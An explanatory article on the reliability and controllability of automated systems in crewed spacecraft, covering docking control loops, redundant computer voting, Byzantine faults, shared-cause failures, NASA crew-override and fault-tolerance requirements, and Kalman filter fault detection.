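# Reliability and controllability of autonomous systems in crewed spaceflight

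## What spacecraft automation does and how it can endanger a crew

Computers do much of the flying on crewed spacecraft. A spacecraft's avionics comprise its flight computers, the data networks between them, and the electronics that link them to sensors, valves and thrusters. In *Failure-Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems*, NASA engineers Hodson, Loveless and colleagues (2024) list the functions of avionics on a crewed vehicle: controlling position and attitude (the direction the vehicle points), detecting failures and starting recovery from them, triggering parachutes and abort systems, and relaying commands from the ground. They warn that the crew can die if any of these functions is lost or performed incorrectly.

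Automation is machinery or software that carries out a function without a person performing each step. Autonomy is the ability to sense, decide and act without help from Earth. *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024) contains NASA's rules for certifying deep-space vehicles and defines the two terms separately. A capsule can run its engine burns automatically and still depend on controllers in Houston to plan them.

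People and software share the flying. On Artemis II, which took four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026, the crew steered the Orion capsule by hand for about 70 minutes, approaching the rocket's spent upper stage and retreating from it. Orion then backed away with an automated engine burn, according to NASA's *Artemis II Flight Update*. NASA leaves many of Orion's other manoeuvres, including large burns, to the automation.

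Automation can hurt a crew by stopping or by acting wrongly. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* separates software that fails silent, producing nothing or lagging badly, from software that produces erroneous output. A watchdog timer, which trips when a computer stops reporting, can detect silence. Wrong output is harder to catch because commands still reach the thrusters and valves in their normal form. Hodson and colleagues complain that some designers analyse only the loss of a function and overlook more dangerous failures, such as inadvertent activation. A parachute that fails to deploy needs different protection from a thruster that fires without a command.

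### One control cycle during a docking

Docking uses many of these functions at once. According to *Artemis II in pictures* (Cutmore, 2026), NASA plans to devote Artemis III, in mid-2027, to rendezvous and docking with commercial lunar landers in Earth orbit. A well-documented older example is the Automated Transfer Vehicle (ATV), a cargo ship that the European Space Agency (ESA) sent to the International Space Station five times between 2008 and 2014. The ATV flew with nobody aboard, but it weighed 20.7 tonnes and steered itself to its docking port, so its errors could harm the station's crew.

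A spacecraft that steers itself to a docking port repeats five steps:

1. Sensors measure the range to the station, the direction of the port and the ship's own rotation.
2. Software estimates the ship's state: position, speed, attitude and rate of turn. It starts from a prediction, which comes from a model of how the ship moves when its thrusters fire, and corrects that prediction with the new measurements.
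3. FDIR (fault detection, isolation and recovery) compares units with one another and with expected values. If a component appears faulty, this logic takes it out of use and switches to another.
4. Software compares the estimated state with the planned approach and selects an action, such as a small correction, a hold or a retreat.
5. Thrusters fire or valves open, the ship's motion changes, and the sensors measure the result.

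In a simple estimator the second step is one line of arithmetic:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

Here K, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight on the sensor. If the model predicts a range of 100 metres, the sensor reads 98 and K is 0.25, the new estimate is 99.5 metres. Raising K makes the estimate more sensitive to sensor errors and less sensitive to model errors. If the range sensor develops a constant error and reads two metres too long, then after enough cycles the estimate will be two metres too long as well. Every later step uses the estimate, so the ship will start braking two metres too close to the station even if its computers and thrusters work perfectly.

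The cycle repeats quickly. The ATV's backup computer worked in slices of 100 milliseconds, according to ESA's *New state of the art software will safeguard ATV rendezvous* (2006). That makes 18,000 slices in the last half hour of an approach, too many for a person to check one by one.

### Who can intervene

Backup software, mission control and the crew can each step in when the cycle goes wrong, and the ATV had all three. Three identical main computers flew the ship and monitored one another. A separate backup, the Monitoring and Safing Unit, checked the ship's position and the main computers' performance against pre-programmed values. If it detected a critical failure or an unsafe path, it would cut out the main system and move the ship away from the station. It had its own sensors, batteries and thrusters, and shared little with the main system except propellant. Its program had 15,000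 of the ship's roughly one million lines of code, because ESA's engineers wanted software small enough to test completely. In ESA's *ATV* (2010), the astronaut Jean-François Clervoy compared the arrangement to a captain and a co-pilot with a flying instructor behind them.

Controllers in Toulouse had to give a "go" before the ATV entered each new phase, and they could stop the approach even if the astronauts saw nothing wrong. The controllers had more data, but the crew's few measurements, mostly of the ship's position relative to the station, gave them an independent check. ESA's *Astronaut's role in mission control* explains that no window faced the ship, so the crew followed it on a video screen from about 250 metres out. ESA's *Doing what ATV does best* (2014) shows Alexander Gerst checking the approach speed by holding a plastic ruler against that screen. The crew could not steer the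 ship, but they could command it to hold, retreat, escape or abort. Escape and abort both sent it away, but abort used independent software and hardware in case the main computers failed completely.

If something failed while the ship was more than 20 metres away, the crew's main task was to report it, since controllers still had time to choose the best response. Inside 20 metres, the astronauts could send the ship away themselves. The ship took about half an hour to cover the last 250 metres, an average of 14 centimetres a second including any pauses. At that speed, a ship covers 20 metres in less than two and a half minutes.

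The ATV had to remain safe after any two failures without human help, so its design did not rely on the crew to keep the station safe. ESA has nonetheless described the astronauts as an extra layer of safety, though when writing about the maiden flight it called them a last resort that added no layer to the ship's own architecture.

### Reliability and controllability

Reliability is the probability that a system does its job for a stated time under stated conditions. Bayt includes people in the system, along with hardware and software. Controllability, as used here, is the ability of crew or ground to notice what automation is doing, stop or redirect it, and bring the vehicle to a safe state in the time available. (Control theorists use the word more narrowly, for whether the available actuators can drive a system from one state to any other.) The two properties enter the risk to a crew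 separately:

P(harm) = P(dangerous failure) × P(nobody stops it in time, given that failure)

Suppose one system fails dangerously on one flight in 10,000 and nobody can stop it, while a second fails dangerously on one flight in 100 but the crew catch 99 of every 100 failures. Both carry a risk of one in 10,000 per flight. Better displays or more training could make the second system safer, but not the first, whose safety depends entirely on a failure rate too low for a few test flights to confirm.

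The second probability is conditional because a failure can also mislead the people who should catch it. If the steering software and the crew's display both use the same faulty sensor, the display will show the same wrong data that the software is using.

Early ascent from Earth is an example of low controllability. Bayt explains that for roughly the first 100,000 feet (about 30 kilometres), a rocket must keep within tight limits on its path and attitude to avoid overloading or overheating its structure. The crew typically get those limits only from the automated guidance, and manual control has no benefit if all they can do is follow that guidance by hand.

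### Time to harm and time to intervene

Hodson and colleagues use the term "time to effect" for the interval between a failure and its consequences for the vehicle or crew. People need time too. Buckland, Parisi and colleagues (2022), in *NASA's Identified Risk of Adverse Outcomes Due to Inadequate Human-Systems Integration Architecture*, break the human response into a chain: detect the event, diagnose it, decide what to do, and do it. Human intervention works only if

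detection + diagnosis + decision + action + signal delay < time to effect

The signal delay is zero when the crew act alone. When the total time is too long, the vehicle has to depend on onboard automation and on designs that keep a failed part from affecting the others.

Apollo 13 came close to this limit in 1970. Controllers believed that a failing fuel cell had 18 minutes of power left. In that time the crew had to start up the lunar module, their lifeboat, and save the navigation data in the command module's computer, a transfer that normally took about 20 minutes. Controllers shortened the procedure while talking the crew through it, and the astronauts kept asking questions and confirming steps. In *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions*, Parisi, Panontin and colleagues (2023) think the exchange might have broken down with a round-trip delay of 5 to 14 seconds.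 At 14 seconds, the delays in 77 question-and-answer exchanges would take up nearly all of the 18 minutes.

Delays of that length may be normal on the new lunar missions. A signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, according to ESA's *Enabling effective communication for human space exploration beyond Low Earth Orbit* (2023), and Apollo crews experienced a round-trip delay of about 3 seconds. In *The Impact of Delayed Communication on NASA's Human-Systems Operations*, Parisi, McTigue and colleagues (2024) expect 4 to 14 seconds on Artemis. Their 2023 paper attributes the increase to the Deep Space Network, NASA's system of large antennas. *Communication Delays in Cislunar Space* gives a different estimate of 4 to 12 seconds each way.

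The communication delay between Earth and Mars reaches 24 minutes each way, and the Sun blocks contact for nearly two weeks when it comes between the two planets. The Artemis II crew also lost all contact with Earth, for a shorter time, while they were behind the Moon.

Parisi and colleagues reconstructed Apollo and space station incidents to estimate which tasks would have to move from the ground to the crew as the communication delay grows. They had no mission data for delays above 3 seconds, so the lower rows of the table are estimates.

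| Round-trip delay | Effect on the division of work |
|---|---|
| Near zero (space station) | Ground commands the vehicle, watches the crew's work and intervenes at once |
| About 3 seconds (Apollo) | Crew take over piloting and other tasks that need direct manual control |
| 5 to 10 seconds | Ground may be too late to catch a crew member's mistake |
| 1 to 5 minutes | Crew make some urgent decisions alone |
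| About 10 minutes or more | Crew handle the immediate response; ground helps with planning and analysis |

### Automation that acts and automation that advises

Guidance, abort and life-support systems act on the vehicle directly. Alarms, diagnoses and recommendations are decision support, so they harm a crew only through what people do or fail to do in response. A false alarm can lead a crew to shut down healthy equipment, and a missed fault can leave them unaware of a danger until it is too late to act.

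In 2013, a pump in one of the space station's two cooling loops shut down automatically on a low-temperature warning, and about 30 alarms sounded. The other loop could not carry the full load, so critical equipment was in danger of overheating. A flight controller restarted the stopped loop while colleagues worked out which systems to power down, but half an hour into the incident the loop was still too cold. The repair took 12 days of round-the-clock work and ended with a spacewalk to replace the pump module.

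Parisi and colleagues then worked through the first two hours on paper as if the station were on its way to Mars, with a 20-minute communication delay each way. A crew of four would have to sort through the alarms, restart the pump, choose what to switch off and test a suspect valve. Controllers would not risk sending commands because they could not see the vehicle's current condition. On such a voyage, a crew would rely on onboard advice for much of what more than 80 specialists on the ground now provide. NASA's *Risk of Adverse Mission Outcomes Due to Earth Independent Human-Systems Operations* covers the danger that crews without that ground support will be unable to deal with critical malfunctions.

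### Four sources of wrong information

Either kind of automation can go wrong without a hardware failure if its information is incorrect. That information comes from sensors, models, stored data and commands, and Prokop's collection of incidents includes an example of an error in each.

- Sensor input: in 1999 the uncrewed Mars Polar Lander shut off its landing engine too early because its software misinterpreted a signal as touchdown.
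- Models: in 1965 Gemini 3 came down 84 kilometres short because of an incorrect estimate of the capsule's lift. The crew's manual corrections kept the error from being larger.
- Stored data: later that year Gemini 5 landed 130 kilometres short because of an error in the data on Earth's rotation.
- Commands: in 1968 an operator's input accidentally erased computer memory on Apollo 8, and people had to repair the damage by hand.

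Prokop's own categories differ slightly in that errors in models fall under code and logic, together with ordinary programming mistakes. Assigning a failure to a category also requires judgement. Mars Polar Lander counts as a sensor case, though one could equally blame the software's assumption about what indicates a landing.

Information can also be missing or late. For mission control, missing telemetry has much the same effect as a failed sensor. NASA's *Key Considerations When Developing Avionics for Safety-Critical Systems* (2024) distinguishes missing, incorrect and mistimed data, and adds that a fault may look different to different receivers. One computer might receive a range of 99 metres while another receives 101 metres from the same faulty unit.

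### What kinds of evidence exist

Design theory can show which failures a system should survive, but only under its designers' assumptions about how parts fail. Tests before flight check some of those assumptions. However, Prokop points out that tests based only on the requirements or on existing code may never reveal that necessary code is missing.

Past incidents show what designers and testers overlooked. Prokop's 55 cases are those that two NASA teams could find with credible documentation. They show how software tends to fail, but not how often, because nobody counted the flights on which similar software worked. Accident investigations examine single events in more detail, but Leveson, an engineer at MIT, found that investigators implicated software in several spacecraft accident reports without investigating how engineers had developed it. Operating records add smaller faults that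 crews and controllers caught in time, mostly on missions close to Earth, where the ground could help almost immediately.

Experiments can vary one condition at a time, such as the signal delay or the accuracy of an alarm, but their participants are not in danger and are often not astronauts. Some conditions have also received little testing. Of the 32 experimental results that Parisi and colleagues coded in their 2024 review, only one involved a delay in the lunar range, and its participants were air traffic controllers handling simulated drones. Similarly, a learned system, whose behaviour comes from training data instead of hand-written rules, may handle familiar faults well in a trial but not a fault that neither the training data nor the trial included.

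## Design theory and safety rules for redundancy and human override

Designers protect a critical function from hardware failure by giving several units the same job. For example, three identical computers might receive the same measurements, run the same program and each compute a command. If one breaks and produces a different command, the other two outvote it, and no one has to diagnose the fault for the vehicle to keep flying. Hodson and colleagues call this masking. The alternative is detection, in which the system identifies the failed unit and takes it out of use. Failures that take effect quickly often need masking, because detection and switching may take too long.

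### How redundant computers vote

For a command such as opening a valve, a majority vote selects the output that at least two of the three computers agree on. The computers must use identical inputs and stay synchronized, since working computers with slightly different readings can reach different answers. For a continuous quantity such as range, designers can select the middle value instead. If three sensors read 98, 99 and 250 metres, the middle value is 99, whereas the average would be 149.

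Two computers can form a self-checking pair, which compares their answers and sends no output if they differ, since two are too few for a majority vote. If each computer fails with probability 0.001, the pair loses its output about twice in 1,000 uses, twice as often as a single computer. But it sends a wrong command only if both computers produce the same wrong answer. Hodson and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between availability (providing the service at all) and integrity (never providing a wrong result that looks right). They recommend high-integrity parts for the systems that automatically destroy a straying rocket, where a false command would be a disaster.

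With three voting computers, the vote fails when two or more of them fail. If each fails with probability p = 0.001 and the failures are independent, then

P(vote defeated) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.000003

The first term covers the three ways in which exactly two computers can fail, and the second covers the failure of all three. The total probability of failure is about 3 in a million, more than 300 times lower than for one computer.

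### Byzantine faults

A vote also depends on the healthy computers starting from the same data, and a faulty unit can prevent this by sending them different readings. Engineers call this a Byzantine fault, after *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease, which compares faulty computers to traitorous generals who send conflicting messages about a planned attack. The paper proves that a group needs at least 3f + 1 participants to reach agreement when f of them may be faulty in this way.

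An example with one fault shows why three participants are too few. Suppose a sensor unit S sends a range in metres to computers A and B, which then report to each other what they received. The healthy computers must settle on the same value, and if S is healthy, it must be the value S sent.

- Suppose B is faulty. S sends 99 to both computers, but B reports to A that it received 101. A must use 99, because S is healthy.
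- Suppose S is faulty. It sends 99 to A and 101 to B, and B correctly reports 101.

A receives 99 from S and 101 from B in both cases, so it cannot tell the cases apart and must use 99 in both. By the same reasoning, B must use 101 in the second case, so two healthy computers act on different values. More rounds of messages do not help, because the faulty unit can keep sending messages that make the two cases look the same.

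A third computer, C, solves the problem. If a faulty S sends 99 to A and 101 to B and C, then after the exchange all three computers hold 99, 101 and 101, and all choose 101. If C is faulty instead, A and B each hold two copies of the true reading and can ignore whatever C sends. If S sends a different value to each computer, all three still hold the same three values after the exchange and can apply a fixed rule, such as taking the middle one.

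The first argument extends to f faults by replacing each of the three participants with a group of f units, which shows that 3f units are too few. The proof assumes that a faulty unit can misreport what it received. Fewer units are needed if messages carry digital signatures that a faulty unit cannot forge.

| Faults to survive | If failed units go silent (f + 1) | If failed units send the same wrong value to everyone (2f + 1) | If failed units send different values to different receivers (3f + 1) |
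|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

Hodson and colleagues give the example of a lander with three altimeters, each connected to its own interface unit. Each interface unit sends its altimeter's reading to three flight computers, which exchange what they received before selecting the middle value. For any one reading, the four participants are the interface unit and the three computers.

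The Space Shuttle had a fault of this sort in 2008, during fuelling for the STS-124 mission. According to Prokop (2022), in *Software Common Mode Failure Incidence*, a cracked diode in another box caused four computers to receive four different signals from the same sensor input. No two computers agreed, and the fuelling attempt ended. The box and the four computers make five participants, which is enough to tolerate one fault by the formula. But extra participants help only if the computers exchange and reconcile their inputs before acting on them.

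### Failures with a shared cause

The figure of 3 in a million assumed that one computer's failure has no bearing on another's. In practice, a power surge, a fire, a radiation storm or a bad batch of parts can disable several units together. Suppose that a tenth of each computer's failures come from causes that disable all three. Then

P(vote defeated) ≈ 0.1 × 0.001 + 3 × (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001

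The vote now fails about once in 10,000 uses, more than 30 times as often as before, and nearly all of these failures come from shared causes. Adding more computers barely helps. With five computers, at least three must fail separately to defeat the vote, so the risk from separate failures almost disappears. The risk from shared causes is unchanged, so the vote still fails about once in 10,000 uses.

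A tenth is an illustrative figure, but evidence from real equipment also contradicts the assumption that identical units fail independently. Miller, Leggett and Kramer-White (2008), in *Design Development Test and Evaluation (DDT&E) Considerations*, reviewed how often such units fail together. They found few spacecraft with enough copies of a unit to study third and fourth failures, so they used estimates from nuclear power stations. Those estimates put the chance of a third unit failing at about 57% once two had failed, and the chance of a fourth failing at about 65% once three had failed. They attach wide uncertainty to both figures when applying them to spacecraft.

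Suppose that the first unit fails once in 1,000 uses and the second also fails in a tenth of those cases. With the nuclear figures, three units all fail in about 57 of every million uses, and four units in about 37. Adding the fourth unit reduces the risk of total failure by only about a third. If the units failed independently, all four would fail together once in a trillion uses.

Miller and colleagues conclude that a backup of a different kind, even one that is only 90% effective, does more good than a third or fourth identical unit. In the voting example, a backup that worked in nine out of ten cases where voting failed would reduce the risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. Russia's Soyuz capsule has such a backup for its return to Earth. If it loses its main attitude control, it can make a ballistic entry, a steeper descent that does not need precise steering.

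A backup with a different design can still fail along with the main system if the two share something else. NASA (2023) gives the example of two dissimilar systems whose power cables run through one conduit, so a single cut disables both. Boeing's Starliner capsule had many thrusters, but several failed in 2024 from shared causes.

### Separately written programs

Software is the extreme case of shared failure, because identical computers running the same faulty program on the same data will all produce the same error at the same moment, and voting among them will not detect it. Bayt calls the simultaneous failure of every copy the "most insidious" software failure. If a division by zero stops all the computers, the only remedy may be to restart them, which can take longer than the crew have.

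One proposed solution is N-version programming, in which several teams independently write programs from the same specification and the computers vote on the results. The method works best if the teams make different mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986).

Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decided, from radar data, whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program. Six versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If the versions had failed independently, two or more should have failed together on about 126 inputs. They failed together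 on 1,255, including two on which eight versions failed.

Susan Brilliant then joined Knight and Leveson to trace the errors, and they published the results in 1990. Some programmers had made the same logical mistake, while others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same unusual inputs. Parts of the problem were hard for everyone, so keeping the programmers apart could not make their failures independent.

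The experiment's results still suggest that voting among separate programs improves reliability. An average version failed on about 700 of the million inputs, while the published counts imply that a vote among three versions would have failed on about 37 on average. That is a 19-fold improvement, but if the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed on fewer than two inputs. Supporters of N-version programming objected that the students' development process had not been rigorous enough. Knight and Leveson replied that they had tested only the claim of independence, on which the most optimistic reliability calculations depended.

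The aviation industry is similarly cautious about the method. Its software standard, DO-178C, quoted by Prokop, warns that the protection from dissimilar programs is "not usually measurable". Comparing versions can also shut down a working function when their answers differ by more than the permitted margin. Developers therefore usually test the first version fully even when they add a second.

### The Space Shuttle's backup software

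The Space Shuttle combined both approaches. It had five computers of the same model. During launch and landing, four of them ran identical primary software from IBM and compared their results. All four sent commands at once to many of the hydraulic actuators that moved the engines and control surfaces, and three healthy channels could physically overpower a faulty fourth. The crew could switch off a computer that disagreed with the others.

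An error in the primary software could still make all four primary computers fail, so the fifth computer ran a backup program written by a different company, Rockwell. It tracked the flight by monitoring the data that passed between the sensors and the primary computers, but it sent no flight-control commands until the commander or pilot pressed a button on the hand controller. It then took over from all four. Rockwell kept the program small by including little beyond what the crew needed to reach orbit or return safely.

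A person made the decision to switch because software has trouble recognising its own wrong output. An independent monitoring program could watch for errors, but Prokop asks what happens if the monitor is wrong. She notes that most space systems rely on people to judge whether the software is behaving as expected.

No Shuttle crew ever had to use the backup software in flight, so its record does not show how well it would have worked. Before the first Shuttle launch in 1981, a timing error in the primary system put the computers out of step. The backup treated the mistimed data as noise and did not initialise, and NASA postponed the launch by two days. The two programs had different authors, but the backup needed data from the primary computers, so an error in the primary system could disable it.

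### What NASA requires

NASA's current rules are in two documents. The 2023 standard keeps the technical requirements from NASA's older human-rating rules unchanged. Bayt's document applies similar requirements to new deep-space systems but leaves Orion and its rocket under the older rules. The table gives each requirement's number and key words.

| Subject | NASA: NASA-STD-8719.29, baseline, 12 December 2023 | Bayt: HEOMD-003, Revision B, 21 May 2024 |
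|---|---|---|
| Fault tolerance | 4.3.1: "at least single failure tolerance to catastrophic events" | 5.2.2: "at least single failure tolerance to catastrophic hazards" |
| Operation without Earth | 4.3.9: "autonomous operation of system and subsystem functions" whose loss would be catastrophic | 5.2.10: "autonomous-from-Earth operation" of the same functions |
| Crew override | 4.4.2: crew can "manually override higher level software control and automation" if the change to manual control "will not cause a catastrophic event" | 5.3.2: nearly the same words and the same condition |
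| Manual control | 4.5.1: crew can "manually control the flight path and attitude of their spacecraft", except during part of the climb through the atmosphere | 5.4.1: the same words, with the exception for ascent in a note |
| Abort | 4.7.1.2: "abort capability from the launch pad until Earth-orbit insertion"; later clauses cover orbit, lunar transit and lunar descent | 5.6.1.1 and 5.6.2.1: abort without help from Earth during lunar transit, in lunar orbit and during lunar descent |

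The rules require designs to tolerate at least one failure, and each programme must analyse its own hazards to decide whether it needs to tolerate more. An earlier edition, which Miller and colleagues discuss, required tolerance of two failures. The rules exempt primary structure and the walls of pressure vessels, because a capsule cannot carry a second hull. Designers must control the risk of these parts failing with strength margins and inspection. NASA's independent technical authorities and the director of the Johnson Space Center must agree to any other exemption, and the director accepts the risk on the crew's behalf.

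Emergency equipment does not count towards the minimum, because equipment such as an escape system may save the crew from an exploding rocket but does not prevent the explosion. Returning to Earth early with the ordinary systems does count. The vehicle must also survive at least one accidental action by an astronaut or ground controller, even when something else has already failed.

For software, the 2023 standard requires a way to limit the harm from dangerous behaviour, including wrong output, since developers of complex programs can rarely prove that none exists. Bayt sets out three options:

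1. Provide another way to perform the function, possibly with dissimilar software. NASA prefers this option.
2. Repair or restart the software, if there is enough time before the failure harms the crew.
3. Accept the risk and justify it. Bayt expects this for some "blackout zones", phases in which a common software failure would leave too little time for any remedy.

Because the spacecraft must be able to operate without Earth, the crew must not depend on mission control for anything that keeps them alive. NASA's *HR-39*, a page of guidance for software engineers, goes further and recommends planning for a crew who are absent or incapacitated. Bayt applies the same idea to take-off from the Moon. Once the ascent has begun, the vehicle must be able to complete it without the crew or outside communication, though the crew may still override the vehicle.

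In both documents, manual control means that the crew can, at a minimum, bypass the automated guidance and command the flight control system directly. Choosing from a menu that the guidance offers does not qualify. NASA considers a fully independent control system the most robust solution. If a software failure stops the main flight computers, a hand controller that sends its signals through them will not work.

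### Where the guidance is thin

The requirements set goals and leave most of the engineering to each programme. Hodson and colleagues complain that the requirements offer "little guidance" on designing avionics for a crewed vehicle. The 2023 standard does not mention voting or Byzantine faults. It lets the programme and the technical authorities decide when a backup must differ from the main system, a choice it calls "often controversial".

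Hodson and colleagues recommend counting failures by fault containment region rather than by component. A region contains everything that one fault could affect, such as all the parts on one power supply. A designer who counts each chip as a component might claim to tolerate a single failure, although the fault that damaged the chip could spread through the whole box. If the crew would die from the loss of two functions together, and the vehicle must tolerate f failures, designers must spread those functions over at least f + 1 regions. This rule keeps some equipment working, but it does not provide the kind of agreement that requires 3f + 1 participants.

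Hodson and colleagues also ask designers to list the failures their system will not survive. Some designs survive two units that go silent but only one that sends wrong data. A designer who rules out a failure as too unlikely should still include it in the reliability calculation. Where there are no data on how units fail, Hodson and colleagues suggest assuming pessimistic figures, for example that 10% of failures are Byzantine.

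### Who has final authority

The Soviet Union and the United States began with different approaches to human override. Vostok, the capsule that carried Yuri Gagarin in 1961, flew automatically unless something went wrong. A code locked its manual controls because Soviet doctors did not know whether a person would think clearly in weightlessness. NASA's Mercury capsule could also fly by itself, and a chimpanzee orbited the Earth in one before John Glenn did. But the Mercury astronauts, who were test pilots, pressed for a window and effective manual controls.

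SpaceX's Dragon, Boeing's Starliner and Russia's Soyuz normally dock automatically while their crews watch, ready to take over. Engineers still disagree about how much the automation should be able to do without permission and when the crew should be able to stop it.

Automation is easier to justify than human control when time is short. A failing rocket can break up before anyone has read the display, so NASA requires the vehicle to detect an impending catastrophe during launch and start the abort automatically. Automation also keeps working if acceleration or illness disables the crew. Those who favour human control reply that automation can respond only to dangers its designers anticipated. NASA partly agrees, acknowledging in its 2023 standard that sensors cannot detect every catastrophic failure in advance.

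The pilots' best argument is that a programming error can stop four computers at once without stopping an astronaut, who can also improvise in a situation that nobody foresaw. In this sense the crew are a dissimilar backup, but they are not fully independent if their displays use the same sensors as the automation or their commands pass through the same computers. People also introduce errors. On Apollo 10, a wrongly set switch sent the lunar module tumbling near the Moon, and the commander had to stop it by hand, so both sides can cite the incident.

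NASA's rules divide authority according to the situation. During launch, the automation, the crew and ground controllers can each start an abort. A necessary abort is therefore missed only if all three miss the danger, but a false alarm from any one can end the mission. NASA lets the crew and ground controllers start an abort because they probably have more data than the automatic system.

The crew can also block an automatic abort, but only where switching to manual control would not itself be catastrophic. The programme and its technical authorities decide before the flight where that condition holds. In the fastest phases of flight, the crew may therefore be bound by a decision that engineers made years earlier. This is reasonable if the engineers predicted the failure correctly, but otherwise the crew may recognise the mistake and be unable to correct it.

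### The assumption of independence

Design theory cannot show that its assumptions hold, and a single assumption can greatly change the result. Hodson and colleagues compare two reliability models of the same system, a main computer with one backup. The first model assumes that the backup takes over after every failure of the main computer, while the second assumes that it fails to detect some of them. The first predicts 62% higher reliability over a year.

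The 2023 standard states that calculated risks are "not in themselves sufficient to determine that a system is safe". Spacecraft also fly too rarely for experience to show whether they are safe. Miller and colleagues point out that design flaws and other shared causes of failure usually become less common as a system matures, but few space vehicles fly often enough to reach a stage where only random part failures remain.

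In the voting example, the failure rate depends heavily on the assumed proportion of failures that have shared causes. If that proportion is a tenth, the vote fails about once in 10,000 uses. If it is a hundredth, the vote fails about once in 77,000 uses, and if it is zero, about once in 333,000. The formula does not determine the proportion, so designers have to estimate it from the history of similar equipment, which may be limited for a new spacecraft.

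## How software tells a real fault from a bad reading

Voting fails when most sensors share an error, and it is impossible when only one is working. Flight software therefore also compares each measurement with a prediction from its own model of how the vehicle moves. Engineers call the difference the residual. A large residual means something is wrong, but the software needs more evidence to tell a broken sensor from a real danger.

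### Predicting and correcting

Navigation software usually makes this comparison with a Kalman filter. The filter corrects its prediction as in the docking cycle, but it also accounts for how noisy the measurements are, as Cantone and Chirkis explain in *Safety Considerations With Kalman Filters* (2019). It calculates the weight K from the uncertainties of the prediction and the sensor, both expressed as variances (squared standard deviations).

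For a single quantity such as range, the filter repeats four steps:

1. Predict the range by moving the last estimate forward in time. Add an allowance Q to its variance for whatever the model leaves out. The result is the prediction variance P.
2. Subtract the predicted range from the measured range to get the residual r.
3. Calculate the weight K = P / (P + R), where R is the variance of the sensor's errors.
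4. Correct the estimate: new estimate = prediction + K × r. The new variance is (1 − K) × P.

Suppose the last estimate put a ship 101.4 metres from its docking port, with a variance of 0.75 square metres. The ship is closing at 14 centimetres a second, so the model predicts a distance of 100 metres ten seconds later. Adding a Q of 0.25 to the variance gives a prediction variance P of 1. If the sensor's variance R is 3, K is 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25, the same weight as in the earlier docking example. A reading of 98 metres gives a residual of −2 metres and a new estimate of 99.5 metres. The variance falls back to 0.75, so K will be the same in the next cycle.

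Spacecraft filters do this for many quantities at once, using matrices instead of single variances. The filter that Orion uses during ascent and entry estimates 40 quantities, including position, velocity, attitude and sensor errors, according to Sullivan and D'Souza (2023), in *Extended Kalman Filter Performance on the Artemis-1 Mission*. Orion's filters are extended Kalman filters, which approximate curved relationships with straight lines over short intervals.

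NASA has used navigation filters since the 1960s, including on more than a hundred Shuttle missions. *Navigation Filter Best Practices* (Carpenter and D'Souza, 2025) reports that no one has attributed a failure to these filters. It also warns that an extended Kalman filter's estimate can never be guaranteed to stay close to the true state, so designers need ways to detect a bad estimate and restart the filter.

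### Testing the residual

A residual of 2 metres may be ordinary for one sensor and alarming for another. The filter therefore divides it by the standard deviation it expects:

z = r / √(P + R)

In the docking example, the residual's standard deviation is √(1 + 3) = 2 metres, so a residual of −2 metres is one standard deviation from zero. If the errors follow a normal distribution, 99.7% of residuals lie within three standard deviations. Setting the limit there would reject any reading more than 6 metres from the prediction. A reading of 92 metres gives z = −4, so the filter ignores it. For several measurements at once, the filter combines the residuals into one squared distance and uses a chi-square distribution to check whether it falls within the range that noise alone should produce.

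Carpenter and D'Souza recommend giving operators three settings for each type of measurement: apply the test, reject everything, or accept everything regardless of the test. The last setting is useful when the filter is at fault. If its calculated variance P becomes far too small, the gain K also becomes small, so new readings barely change the estimate. The estimate can then drift until the filter rejects accurate measurements. If the estimate is still sound, operators can keep it and enlarge P.

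Orion's filters reduce this risk by giving very accurate measurements less weight when the prediction is very uncertain, so P does not shrink too quickly. Sullivan and D'Souza identify three occasions when this could matter on Artemis I, the uncrewed flight around the Moon in 2022. One was when the launch escape system separated and uncovered the satellite-navigation antennas.

Rejecting bad readings protects the estimate only for a time. Suppose the range sensor in the example suddenly reads 8 metres too long. The filter rejects the first reading and uses its prediction instead. Without a correction, P grows by 0.25 in each cycle, which widens the rejection limit. Ignoring random noise, the filter rejects 13 readings in a row, then accepts the fourteenth and moves the estimate 4.7 metres in the wrong direction. The software needs to count rejections and respond before the filter accepts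 a bad reading. Sullivan and D'Souza note that repeated rejections can mean either that the sensor has failed or that the filter has diverged from the truth.

On Artemis I, Orion's filters rejected no measurements, although each of the three navigation channels processed more than two million star-tracker readings. Other software had already removed stale and invalid data. The result suggests that the filters' limits seldom reject good readings, but it offers little evidence of how well they would catch bad ones.

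### Sensor, model or vehicle

The residual combines two errors and does not show their separate sizes:

residual = sensor error − prediction error

If a distance reading is 8 metres shorter than predicted, the sensor may be wrong, the software may have the wrong mass or thrust for the ship, or a stuck thruster may be pushing the ship towards the station. The crew should ignore the reading if the sensor is at fault, but they may need to retreat at once if a thruster is stuck.

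Physical limits can rule out some explanations. If the ship's thrusters can accelerate it by at most 2 centimetres per second squared, a stuck thruster can move it at most 1 metre from its predicted position in ten seconds. An 8-metre residual that appears within one ten-second cycle must therefore have another cause. After 30 seconds, a stuck thruster could have moved the ship 9 metres, so the limit no longer rules out a stuck thruster as the cause of an 8-metre residual.

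When a range sensor disagrees with the software's prediction, a second sensor of a different type can help show which is wrong. For example, a camera can estimate range from the apparent size of the docking port. If only the range sensor or only the prediction agrees with the camera, the other is probably wrong. A second copy of the range sensor gives weaker evidence, because a misleading reflection could fool both.

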